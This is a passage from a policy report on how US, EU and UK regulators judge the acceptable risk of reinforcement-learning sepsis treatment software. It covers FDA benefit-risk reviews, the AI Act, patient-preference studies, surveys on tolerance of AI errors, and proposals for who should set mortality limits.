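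Where urgency begins is less clear. FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but officials at the briefing said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours still meet the criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA left open which decisions are time-critical. A policy for starting norepinephrine in septic shock is clearly urgent. The steroid policy that makes one decision every 24 hours is closer to the line.

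Even when clinicians have enough time to review a recommendation, the manufacturer has to give them information to review. FDA recommends a plain description of the inputs, method, training data and validation results, and disclosure of any missing patient data. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent and the software offers a list of options, but FDA still classes it as a device because doctors can't find out which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the advice. The developer of a sepsis treatment policy could disclose all of this and still leave doctors unable to tell whether confounding had produced the recommendation.

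None of the four criteria for deciding whether software is a device measures how much harm bad advice could do, so they do not set a risk threshold. Software that offered several fluid options once a day might stay outside device regulation even if its first choice was wrong for patients with heart failure. However, the criteria emphasize urgent decisions, which brings many of the most dangerous products under regulation.

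### How FDA weighs benefit and risk

If software counts as a medical device, the evidence FDA requires depends partly on its risk class, which runs from I (lowest) to III (highest). Class III includes devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, if FDA lacks the information to control that risk through its general and special rules. These devices need premarket approval. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Later devices of the same type can then seek 510(k) clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to it.

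A manufacturer seeking premarket approval or De Novo classification must provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective. According to FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers consider the type, size, probability and duration of each benefit, and the severity, frequency and duration of each harm. They also consider uncertainty, alternative treatments, patients' views, measures that reduce the risk, and data the manufacturer could collect after approval.

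Reviewers record their reasoning on a worksheet with nine questions. The first four cover whether there is any clinical benefit, whether the risks are more than minimal, and whether the uncertainty about each is low, medium or high. The fifth is whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If the reviewer can't yet conclude that they do, the next three cover other relevant factors, further safeguards, and studies after approval. If the answer is still no, the last question is whether the device would be beneficial for a narrower use. Policy A, which saved lives overall but caused deaths among patients with heart failure, might be approved at this step for everyone else.

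The worksheet has no cut-off for any of these answers. FDA excludes theoretical risks from the "probable" risks it weighs, and requires scientific evidence that a risk exists. That could be a problem for a learned policy, because the records contain the least evidence about the doses clinicians avoided. The worksheet's section on uncertainty partly makes up for this, because a reviewer can record there that a study had too few patients to detect serious events, or that confounding may have affected the results.

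FDA's hypothetical examples show why a single percentage would not reproduce its decisions. In one, a company has a blood test for women with suspicious mammograms. Women who test negative wait a few months instead of having a biopsy. Of 228 women who tested negative, 3 (1.3%) had cancer. The company proposes 2% as an acceptable limit because about 2% of women in a lower-risk mammogram category are expected to have cancer, and doctors usually advise those women to wait.

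The test meets the company's limit, but FDA might still refuse it. The company has not weighed the benefit of avoiding a biopsy against the harm of a delayed diagnosis, or shown that a missed cancer is equally serious in both groups. The study also does not rule out a rate above the limit, because with 3 cancers in 228 women, the 95% interval extends to nearly 4%.

Another example is an implant that replaces memory in people with dementia. The surgery alone carries an 8% risk of serious adverse events, yet FDA would likely approve the implant because the benefit is large for patients in the early stages, they have no alternative treatment, and many would accept the risk. So an 8% risk may be acceptable for one product when 1.3% is too high for another.

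An implanted heart monitor reviewed by FDA reduced time in hospital for heart failure by about three days, but patients had to spend two days in hospital to have it fitted. FDA decided that a net saving of about one day did not justify the risk of surgery, since similar monitors offered about the same benefit without an implant.

### How much uncertainty FDA accepts

FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) contains statistical thresholds only as illustrations. In the main example, a device for a condition that has resisted other treatments must succeed in more than 70% of patients, and it succeeds in 74% of patients in the study. The number of patients required depends on the one-sided significance level, which is the accepted chance of passing a device whose true success rate is only 70%.

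The same levels can be applied to the earlier sepsis trial, which had to rule out an increase of 2 percentage points in mortality. The table assumes 30% mortality and an 80% chance of passing if the policy makes no difference to mortality.

| Significance level | Patients in FDA's example | Patients per arm in the sepsis trial | Chance of passing if the policy adds 2 deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
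| 2.5% | 535 | 8,200 | 1 in 40 |
| 5% | 385 | 6,500 | 1 in 20 |
| 20% | 125 | 3,000 | 1 in 5 |

The FDA calls 2.5% "conventional" and expects the greatest uncertainty in its examples to be appropriate only rarely. It also states that none of these values is policy. A manufacturer allowed to run a smaller trial would have to collect more data after approval.

FDA may accept more uncertainty for breakthrough devices, which address unmet needs in life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A sepsis policy could plausibly qualify. Sepsis is too common for the separate humanitarian route, which does not require proof of effectiveness but is limited to conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year.

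Collecting evidence after approval works better for some harms than for others. FDA admits that patients have less reason to join a study once they can get the device without enrolling, and it prefers to rely on an existing registry. A registry of patients treated under a sepsis policy could reveal a tenfold overdose, but without a comparison group it could not show whether mortality had risen by 2 percentage points, because nobody would know how many of those patients would have died under usual care.

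FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of device software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The decision-support guidance it reissued on 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### Updated models and automatic dosing

A manufacturer that expects to retrain its policy can ask FDA to approve the process in advance, as part of the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects on benefit and risk. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, but some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

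The limit on changed advice suggested earlier would fit well in a change-control plan. The manufacturer of a sepsis policy could promise to stop and apply again once an updated version would give 5% of patients different advice than the version tested in the trial. A plan that only required each new version to score at least as well in off-policy evaluation would be much weaker, because that evaluation could miss the same errors every time.

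Other rules apply if the software controls the pump itself. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. One of its examples is a system that adjusts the rate of fluid or a blood-pressure drug as the patient's measured blood pressure changes. FDA expects such systems to reduce workload and some dosing errors, but it warns of flawed algorithms, automation bias and staff who can't tell what the system is doing.

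FDA's recommended tests include computer simulation, real equipment connected to a simulated patient, and studies of how staff use the device. The guidance contains no specific recommendations about machine learning, but FDA advises manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of a learned controller with the agency beforehand. A learned policy that doses patients automatically would therefore have the least clinical supervision and no specific guidance on its use of machine learning.

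### The European Union

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so a sepsis policy appears to belong in class III. EU guidance on software also considers how strongly the output determines treatment, and a manufacturer might use this to argue for class IIb.

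In either class, a notified body has to assess the product before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU governments designate to check devices. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. It must also justify the amount of clinical evidence it has. For class III, the regulation normally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in patients, with exceptions such as a modified version of the manufacturer's own device. It doesn't require a randomised trial or set a number of patients.

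EU law requires the clinical evaluation plan to list the parameters the manufacturer will use to decide whether the ratio of benefit to risk is acceptable, given the state of the art in medicine. For a sepsis policy, those could be the non-inferiority margin for mortality and a separate limit for patients with heart failure. The law leaves the manufacturer and the notified body to settle the values.

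The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not state an acceptable level or a method for choosing one. The manufacturer must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds, much as ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk without setting them.

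Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people supervising a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. One group of doctors could miss 17% of dangerous recommendations and another group half, even if their software had the same warnings and override button. Article 9 offers a better basis for asking for the miss rate, because a manufacturer that counts supervision as a risk control needs to know how well that supervision works.

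The AI Act, as adopted, applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed revising the classification rule for software and moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Articles 9 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Even with the delay or the move, device law would still require manufacturers to show that residual risk is acceptable. Manufacturers should check the current legal text before relying on these dates or classes.

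### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the United Kingdom. In Great Britain it applies regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much decision-support software therefore falls into class I, for which manufacturers usually declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move many of these products into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so the same sepsis policy could need assessment by a notified body in Belfast but not in London.

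The NHS in England has two further standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The division is useful for a learned policy because some risks depend on the hospital. A manufacturer can test a dose cap, but only the hospital knows whether its blood pressure readings reach the software on time and how many recommendations each doctor has to review.

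The guidance for these standards includes a sample matrix that combines a harm's severity and likelihood into a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 is unacceptable and a score of 1 needs no further action. A score of 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth, which is easier to meet than ALARP's "gross disproportion" test.

The likelihood categories used for the scores run from "very low" to "very high" and have descriptions instead of rates, so the scores don't set a numerical limit on risk. Two hospitals could agree that excess fluid kills 5 patients in 10,000 and still give the hazard different scores. Organisations can replace the sample matrix with their own, so a hospital that wants consistent scores could attach a rate to each category.

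### One sepsis policy on both routes

Suppose a company has trained a policy on the records of 50,000 patients. The policy recommends a dose of fluid and norepinephrine every four hours for adults with septic shock, and a doctor approves or changes each dose. The company plans to retrain the policy once a year.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Yes, because it gives a specific dose for an urgent decision | Yes, because its purpose is to guide treatment |
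| Class | II or III | Probably III, possibly IIb |
| Who reviews it? | FDA | A notified body |
| Clinical evidence | Enough for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | A clinical investigation if class III, unless an exception applies |
| Acceptable residual risk | FDA weighs benefits, harms and uncertainty | The company sets criteria and the notified body assesses them |
| Yearly retraining | Change-control plan | Assessment of significant changes; the AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance |

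In the United States, the company would first need to determine whether the policy can use the De Novo route or needs premarket approval. FDA already has a class II category for software that predicts a patient's response to fluid and leaves the treatment decision to staff. That supports the company's argument for class II, but its policy also doses vasopressors and was learned from past treatment decisions, so FDA could reasonably treat it as a different and riskier device. The easier De Novo route might still require a trial, because FDA expects innovative moderate-risk devices to need clinical evidence too.

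For either regulator, the company would prepare a risk management file, tests of the software, an evaluation on patient records, and a study of how doctors use the advice. It would then need evidence from patients treated under the policy, but how much is the main uncertainty. FDA's definition of valid scientific evidence ranges from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories, and EU law requires the company to justify its choice of evidence. Neither specifically requires a mortality trial with thousands of patients.

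The company might therefore propose a trial of 300 patients with blood pressure as the main outcome. A reviewer would have good reason to refuse. FDA accepts a substitute for a clinical benefit if it has been validated, but the drug 546C88 raised blood pressure in septic shock while increasing deaths. A trial of that size would also have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for mortality, which is too wide to rule out a large increase in deaths.

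If the company claimed only that the policy reduces fluid in the lungs, a smaller trial could measure the benefit. But the reviewer would still have to decide how large an increase in deaths the trial must rule out, and that decision would determine the number of patients. The law in both places leaves this limit unspecified, although the choice affects patients' safety more than most of the paperwork does.

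### Has a regulator authorised such a policy?

It is unclear whether any regulator has authorised a treatment policy learned from retrospective data by reinforcement learning. The developers of the best-known sepsis policies, the AI Clinician and OVISS, presented them as research systems not ready for use on patients. This suggests that such authorisations are uncommon, if there are any.

FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices gives each device's name, manufacturer and medical specialty, but not how its algorithm learned. To find that out, someone would have to read the published summary of every device that recommends treatment, and a summary may not name the learning method. The existing category for fluid recommenders shows that FDA is willing to authorise software that gives this kind of advice, but it is not a precedent for accepting a policy on evidence from old records.

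### A fixed limit or a judgement for each product?

A numerical limit would make decisions more predictable. A company would know before a trial what result it needed and couldn't redefine acceptable risk after seeing the data. Patients and hospitals could check whether two products had met the same standard. FDA's worksheet doesn't define "medium" or "high", so two reviewers could read the same confidence interval and rate the uncertainty differently.

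The argument for judgement over a fixed limit is that the same risk can be reasonable in one situation and not in another. FDA gives more weight to a small benefit when patients have no alternative, and warns that the balance of benefit and risk for a given type of device may change as new treatments appear. A fixed limit on extra deaths would not account for such differences. A company could also meet a limit on hazardous recommendations per decision by issuing more harmless recommendations, without reducing the number of hazardous ones.

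A regulator can set numerical limits for one product type without setting them for all, as the US has done for continuous glucose monitors that supply readings to automated insulin systems. At least 85% of a monitor's readings below 70 mg/dL must be within 15 mg/dL of the true value, and the manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence. No reading may be below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL. These limits work because a blood test gives the true value for each reading, so a moderately sized study can show whether a monitor meets them.

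A sepsis policy has no such answer for each dose. A regulator could still set numerical limits on things that can be tested directly, such as how often the software displays a dose above its cap or bases its advice on an outdated blood pressure reading. A limit on extra deaths is harder to test, because checking even a limit of 2 in 100 patients takes a trial of more than 16,000 people. If a regulator set a much stricter limit on deaths, no manufacturer could produce the evidence to meet it.

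## Who should decide how much risk is tolerable?

A regulator is best placed to set the limit on extra deaths from a treatment policy, provided it first finds out what risks patients and the public would accept. In practice the manufacturer proposes the limit, although it makes money only if its product passes. Hospitals and clinicians know their patients better but can't detect a small rise in mortality. Surveys can show how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, but many patients with septic shock are too ill to make that choice.

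### Who decides now

The manufacturer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Nobody knows the policy better, but a looser limit lets the manufacturer run a smaller trial and start selling sooner. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues write in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) that developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI, and that it is often unclear how much they considered what users want.

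A regulator or notified body then reviews the criteria and the evidence. Its staff have no stake in the product, but manufacturers' fees fund part of the FDA's device reviews, and manufacturers choose and pay their own notified bodies. Reviewers also rely mainly on evidence the manufacturer collected, and they may know little about the hospitals that will use the policy.

A hospital that installs the software accepts whatever risk remains, sometimes without having discussed it. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a Copenhagen hospital that introduced software to look for arthritis in knee X-rays. The team had planned for almost a year and checked the software's accuracy, but they asked how many errors would be acceptable only after it misclassified the first patient on the first day. The stakes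 were low because trained staff later read every X-ray. The same omission could be fatal with a sepsis policy. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, add that many hospitals lack the resources to oversee AI themselves.

The doctor at the bedside makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which doctors either work out the right dose themselves, so the software adds little, or accept its advice blindly. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, the law professor Nicholson Price warns hospitals not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to govern AI one patient at a time.

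### Who answers for a death

Habli and colleagues set aside the law and ask who would be morally accountable if the AI Clinician harmed a patient. Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an action if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. People who lacked either control or understanding are excused, unless they lost control through recklessness or stayed ignorant through negligence.

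A doctor who accepts a recommended dose meets both conditions for accountability (control and understanding) in that final choice, but doesn't control how the software arrived at the dose and may be unable to find out. For example, the software may have relied on an abnormal blood result that a doctor would have dismissed as a laboratory error. Its developers and safety engineers don't fully meet the conditions either, because they can't specify every clinical situation in advance and best practice for treating sepsis keeps changing. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody fully meets them, and that judgements of accountability should include developers and safety engineers. They also want some consensus, before a system is used, on how much loss of control and how much uncertainty are acceptable.

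Their argument is strongest for harm that no single doctor could notice. Each of policy D's slightly low doses looked reasonable, so it would be unfair to blame the doctors who accepted them. Only someone with data on thousands of patients could have found the problem.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for this kind of harm. If a policy raises mortality from 20% to 22% and saves nobody, 20 of every 22 deaths would have happened anyway, so the chance that the policy caused any particular death is about 9%. Every family that has to prove the policy probably caused the death will lose, even though the policy kills 200 patients in 10,000. The EU's 2024 product liability directive lets people claim for defective software without proving negligence, and lets courts presume a causal link in some technically complex cases, but the claimant must still show that the link is likely.

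A tenfold overdose is easier to take to court than a small rise in mortality because its cause is obvious. But fear of liability can favour usual care even when the policy is better, because a doctor who gives an unusual dose on the software's advice has more to explain after a death than one who gave the usual dose. Courts also can't detect a small rise in mortality case by case, so someone has to set a limit on it beforehand.

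### Asking patients how much risk they would accept

FDA encourages manufacturers to study how patients weigh benefits against risks. The most common method is a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks. A statistical model then estimates how much weight they gave to each feature. The *maximum acceptable risk* is the level at which the harm exactly cancels the benefit. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, give the formula. If every percentage point of risk counts equally, it amounts to

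largest acceptable increase in risk = value of the benefit / value lost per percentage point of risk.

One such experiment concerned paclitaxel-coated devices, which doctors use to reopen narrowed leg arteries. In 2019 the FDA warned that these drug-coated devices might be associated with more deaths over five years. Reed, Sutphin and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying patients' preferences on tradeoffs between mortality risk and reduced need*, asked 272 patients with leg pain from narrowed arteries to make eight choices each. The benefit was a lower chance of needing a repeat procedure, which fell from 30% to 10% at two years and from 40% to 30% at five.

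With a baseline five-year mortality of 8%, patients would on average accept the device as long as mortality stayed below 12.6% (95% interval 11.8 to 13.4). The average patient would therefore have accepted up to 4.6 extra deaths per 100 people to avoid repeat procedures, which is more than the 4 per 100 that the BALANCE antibiotic trial was designed to rule out.

Patients disagreed sharply around this average. About 39% chose the device with lower mortality in at least seven of the eight questions, whatever the benefit. Individual answers also depend on the method. In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2025) asked 249 people about the same kind of device in two ways. The average limits were 13.0% and 13.8%, but for nearly half of the respondents the two results differed by more than 2 percentage points. The average is therefore much more reliable than any one person's estimated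 limit.

After the warning, doctors almost stopped using the devices for a time. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices in PAD* (2023), a later analysis of more than 60,000 Medicare patients found no difference in mortality between those treated with and without them. Patients had been asked to weigh a danger that probably didn't exist. Their answers were still useful for deciding how much risk to allow, but not for estimating the actual risk.

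A survey can also overstate tolerance by measuring it for one risk at a time. In an example by Fairchild and colleagues, patients would accept a 10% risk of either of two side effects alone in return for a given benefit. They would not accept a 10% risk of both, because that would count the benefit twice. If they dislike the two equally, the most they would accept is 5% of each. A sepsis policy that can cause both lung failure and loss of blood flow to the fingers therefore needs a limit on the two risks combined.

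Such studies have influenced FDA decisions. FDA approved an obesity device that had missed the targets of its main trial, relying partly on a survey of the risks patients would take to lose weight (Pink Sheet, *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*). RTI International, which ran the survey with FDA, calls the survey the first patient-preference study to affect the approval of a new device. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that FDA had used such evidence in five completed marketing decisions by 2020, and attributes the low number partly to a lack of standards for these studies.

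FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) replaced the agency's earlier guidance in March and covers more kinds of decisions, from trial design to enforcement. Manufacturers still don't have to submit a preference study, and submitting one doesn't lower the standard of review.

### Patients who cannot choose

Preference studies work best when each patient remains free to refuse. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes a study in which some kidney patients were willing to accept the risk of doing dialysis at home alone. FDA considered this when it extended the approved use of a home dialysis machine. Patients who find the risk too high can still have someone with them.

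A patient in septic shock may be unconscious or confused, and treatment can't wait. Doctors then act in the patient's best interests and consult relatives if they can. The relatives are frightened, may have only minutes, and may never have discussed this situation with the patient. Doctors also don't normally ask for consent to each dose of fluid. A hospital could therefore start using a learned policy on all its septic patients without any of them agreeing to it.

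Research has stricter rules. Since 1996, US regulations have let an ethics committee waive consent for some emergency trials. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients must stand to benefit. Investigators have to consult the communities their patients will come from and publicise the trial's risks before it starts. A trial of a sepsis policy might qualify. But once a regulator has authorised the policy, hospitals have no similar duty to consult, so 300 trial patients could have more say than the 10,000 treated each year afterwards.

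A preference study for sepsis would have to question other people, such as survivors, relatives and adults who might get sepsis one day. Survivors know what intensive care is like, but they are the people for whom treatment worked. The questions would also have to be different, because when a treatment's benefit and risk are both measured in deaths and the numbers are certain, almost everyone will prefer 19% mortality to 20%. Opinions are more likely to differ on uncertainty, such as whether to accept a policy with an estimated mortality of 18% when the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 22% and usual care has a known mortality of 20%. They may also differ on how to compare death with surviving on permanent dialysis.

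The people whose records trained the policy can't settle these questions. The patients in MIMIC were treated in Boston years ago, so the policy can't hurt them now. An ethics committee that approves the release of such records mainly considers those patients' privacy, and nobody at that stage represents the future patients who will bear the risk of the doses. The public does care whose records are used. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits at which AI diagnosed a rash. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the training data represented the US population than if they had no information about the data. Data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients had no such advantage.

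### Can an average limit be fair?

Policy A from the first example would meet a limit on average risk, although it caused 60 deaths among patients with heart failure while preventing 160 among everyone else.

The best argument for using the average is that people don't know which group they will belong to. A healthy 40-year-old who might get sepsis in old age, with or without a weak heart, would sensibly choose the policy with the lowest average mortality. But under that policy, someone who already has heart failure would face a 36% risk of death instead of 30%, with no benefit in return.

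Often nobody has to make this choice. If the hospital keeps heart-failure patients on usual care, the policy saves 160 lives without the 60 deaths. The choice remains when staff can't identify the patients at risk in time, for example because no doctor has diagnosed their heart failure. Rejecting the policy would then result in 100 more deaths overall. An average limit is easier to defend in that case, because the patients don't know which group they belong to either.

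Heart-failure patients' willingness to accept risk for their own benefit doesn't justify a 6-point increase in their risk when other patients get the benefit. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Preferences for Heart Failure Devices* (Reed, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 613 heart-failure patients about an implant that would improve their own daily functioning for a year. About two-thirds belonged to a group that would accept up to a 9% risk of dying from it. Another fifth would accept no more than 3%, and the rest strongly objected to any device.

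The survey also shows that an average can exceed what many patients in a single group would accept. If patients who reject devices count as accepting no risk, the average limit is about 6.6%, more than twice what a third of the patients would accept. Those patients can refuse an implant, but an unconscious patient can't refuse the treatment a policy recommends. There is a good case for setting the limit for patients who can't choose closer to what cautious patients would accept.

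Separate limits can't cover every group. If a trial tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the policy harms none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse or better off, assuming the tests are independent. Someone therefore has to choose a few groups in advance. The manufacturer shouldn't make that choice alone, because it could leave out the group for which the policy is most likely to fail.

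### Do people accept fewer errors from AI?

Several surveys suggest that people want AI to make fewer errors than clinicians, but the evidence for a double standard is weaker than it first appears.

| Respondents | Comparison with humans | Error rate they would accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians | A nurse misses 16% of chest-pain emergencies | 5% |
| Swedish public | The same nurse | 0% |
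| Danish radiology staff | They would accept 11.3% from colleagues | 6.8% |
| German public | No consistent difference from human experts | 5 to 7% |

The Swedish figures come from Arvidsson and colleagues, who mailed questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. Both groups also wanted the AI to raise fewer false alarms than the nurse. Of 100 patients who didn't need a referral, the nurse would refer 66, and respondents would allow the AI to refer 50. But the benchmark was the nurse's actual performance rather than the performance respondents thought a nurse should achieve. People who want an AI to miss no emergencies may want the same from nurses.

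Lenskjold and colleagues asked 44 respondents, including secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, how much error they would accept from humans and from AI. All of them answered about humans first, which may have encouraged them to give a different answer for AI. The software's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, which exceeded the limit respondents set for AI. Human readers had error rates of 10 to 14%, close to the limit set for colleagues.

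*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) is the best test of whether people hold algorithms and human experts to different standards. It surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. For three of the four tasks, the study randomly assigned respondents to judge either algorithms or human experts. Respondents accepted only low error rates from both, and the small differences between the two varied by task. They expected about 20 to 30% of the algorithms' decisions to be wrong, far more than they would accept. None of the tasks was a treatment decision, so the result may not apply to sepsis.

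Smaller studies have mixed findings. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants forgave radiologists for missing a cancer much more readily than they forgave AI. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with this eye condition cared more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. Among Australian dermatologists, 30.3% thought AI should have to match the best-performing dermatologist (*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*).

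Bracic and colleagues also found that the AI's performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI was described as better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood by 18.4 points, and FDA approval raised it by 11.1. People who would choose a visit because a clinician is present may overestimate how much this protects them, given how often clinicians miss errors.

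### Is a stricter standard reasonable?

If usual care is harmful, a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. An AI that missed 10 of 100 chest-pain emergencies would fail the standards of both Swedish groups, even though it would miss 6 fewer than the nurse. Likewise, a regulator that required mortality to fall by at least 2 percentage points would reject a sepsis policy that lowered it by 1 point.

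Two of the Swedish women gave as a reason for strictness that AI errors are systematic, so the same error can affect a great many patients. A doctor who treats 50 septic patients a year and has a habit that raises their mortality by 2 percentage points causes one extra death a year. A policy with the same fault, used on 100,000 patients, causes 2,000 extra deaths. But 2,000 doctors with that habit would cause just as many, and correcting them all would be much harder. The risk of systematic error is a good reason to introduce a policy gradually and monitor it closely, but not to reject one that is known to be safer than usual care.

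Uncertain evidence is a better reason to hold AI to a stricter standard. OVISS appeared to save 5 lives per 100 patients, but the VASSPR trial of earlier vasopressin found no significant difference in survival. If estimates from patient records tend to be 3 percentage points too favourable, requiring an estimated improvement of 3 points only ensures that the policy is no worse than usual care. This reason weakens as the evidence improves, and a large, well-run trial would remove most of it. So it is reasonable to require stronger proof for AI than for established practice, but once that proof exists, it is not reasonable to also require that AI reduce deaths below usual care by some extra margin.

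Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that software slightly less accurate than radiologists might be worthwhile if it relieved a shortage of them. That could be true for assessing arthritic knees, but it seems unlikely to apply to a sepsis policy whose doses a doctor still has to review, because the review takes time and any loss of accuracy can kill patients.

### Comparing the candidates

Rebitschek and colleagues want regulators to oversee the quality and fairness of algorithms. A regulator can hold every manufacturer to the same risk limit, so none of them gains by choosing a looser one. It can also demand data from many hospitals. Its main weaknesses are pressure from industry and little direct contact with patient care.

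Professional bodies know what the treatments do to patients. The Society of Critical Care Medicine already convenes experts to judge the evidence on fluids and vasopressors. Bracic and colleagues describe a related proposal, supported by the Coalition for Health AI and the FDA, for national AI-testing laboratories run by academic medical centres or similar organisations. Patients might trust such centres, since certification by the Mayo Clinic raised people's willingness to choose a visit as much as FDA approval did. But academic centres also develop treatment policies, so experts could be judging their colleagues' work or their own.

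Safety officers in NHS hospitals know local conditions and can have the software switched off within minutes, but they can't measure its effect on mortality. In a hospital with 200 septic patients a year and 20% mortality, a 2-percentage-point increase means 4 extra deaths, while chance alone can easily move the yearly total by 10.

Ethics committees have experience protecting people who can't consent, and are usually independent of the manufacturer. But they judge one study at a time, and two committees could accept different margins for the same policy.

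The case for preference studies, which FDA supports, is that patients live with the consequences and may weigh them differently from doctors. Public deliberation would give people more time than a questionnaire does to learn about the trade-offs before they answer. In University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson calls for an open discussion among developers, medical staff and patients about the balance between missed cases and false alarms. He points out that an AI can avoid missing any disease by declaring everyone sick. The public also has a strong claim to be heard on sepsis because almost anyone could get it.

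| | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | High on the software | Low | Low | Fast |
| Regulator | High on evidence, lower on local conditions | Fairly high | High, through the law | Slow |
| Professional body | High on treatment | Mixed | Moderate | Slow |
| Hospital safety officer | High on local conditions | Mixed | Low outside the hospital | Very fast |
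| Ethics committee | High on consent and trial risks | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Patient survey | High on living with illness | Depends on who pays | High, if the sample is representative | Slow |
| Public deliberation | Low at first, better after briefing | High | High | Slow |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest dividing the work. The regulator would set one limit on extra deaths, and limits for a few vulnerable groups, that apply to all sepsis policies. Before doing so, it would commission a preference study and a public panel, and consult intensive-care specialists. It would publish its reasons, including how it had weighed the cautious minority's preferences against the average. The manufacturer would then have to prove that its policy met the limits, and an ethics committee would protect patients in the trial.

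Surveys and public panels are slow, but that matters less if the regulator consults once and applies the result to many products. It would have to review the limits when treatment improved. Stopping a dangerous policy is more urgent, so each hospital should be able to set stricter limits and switch the software off without asking anyone. Doctors would still decide what each patient receives, but they would no longer be responsible for an average risk they can't observe.
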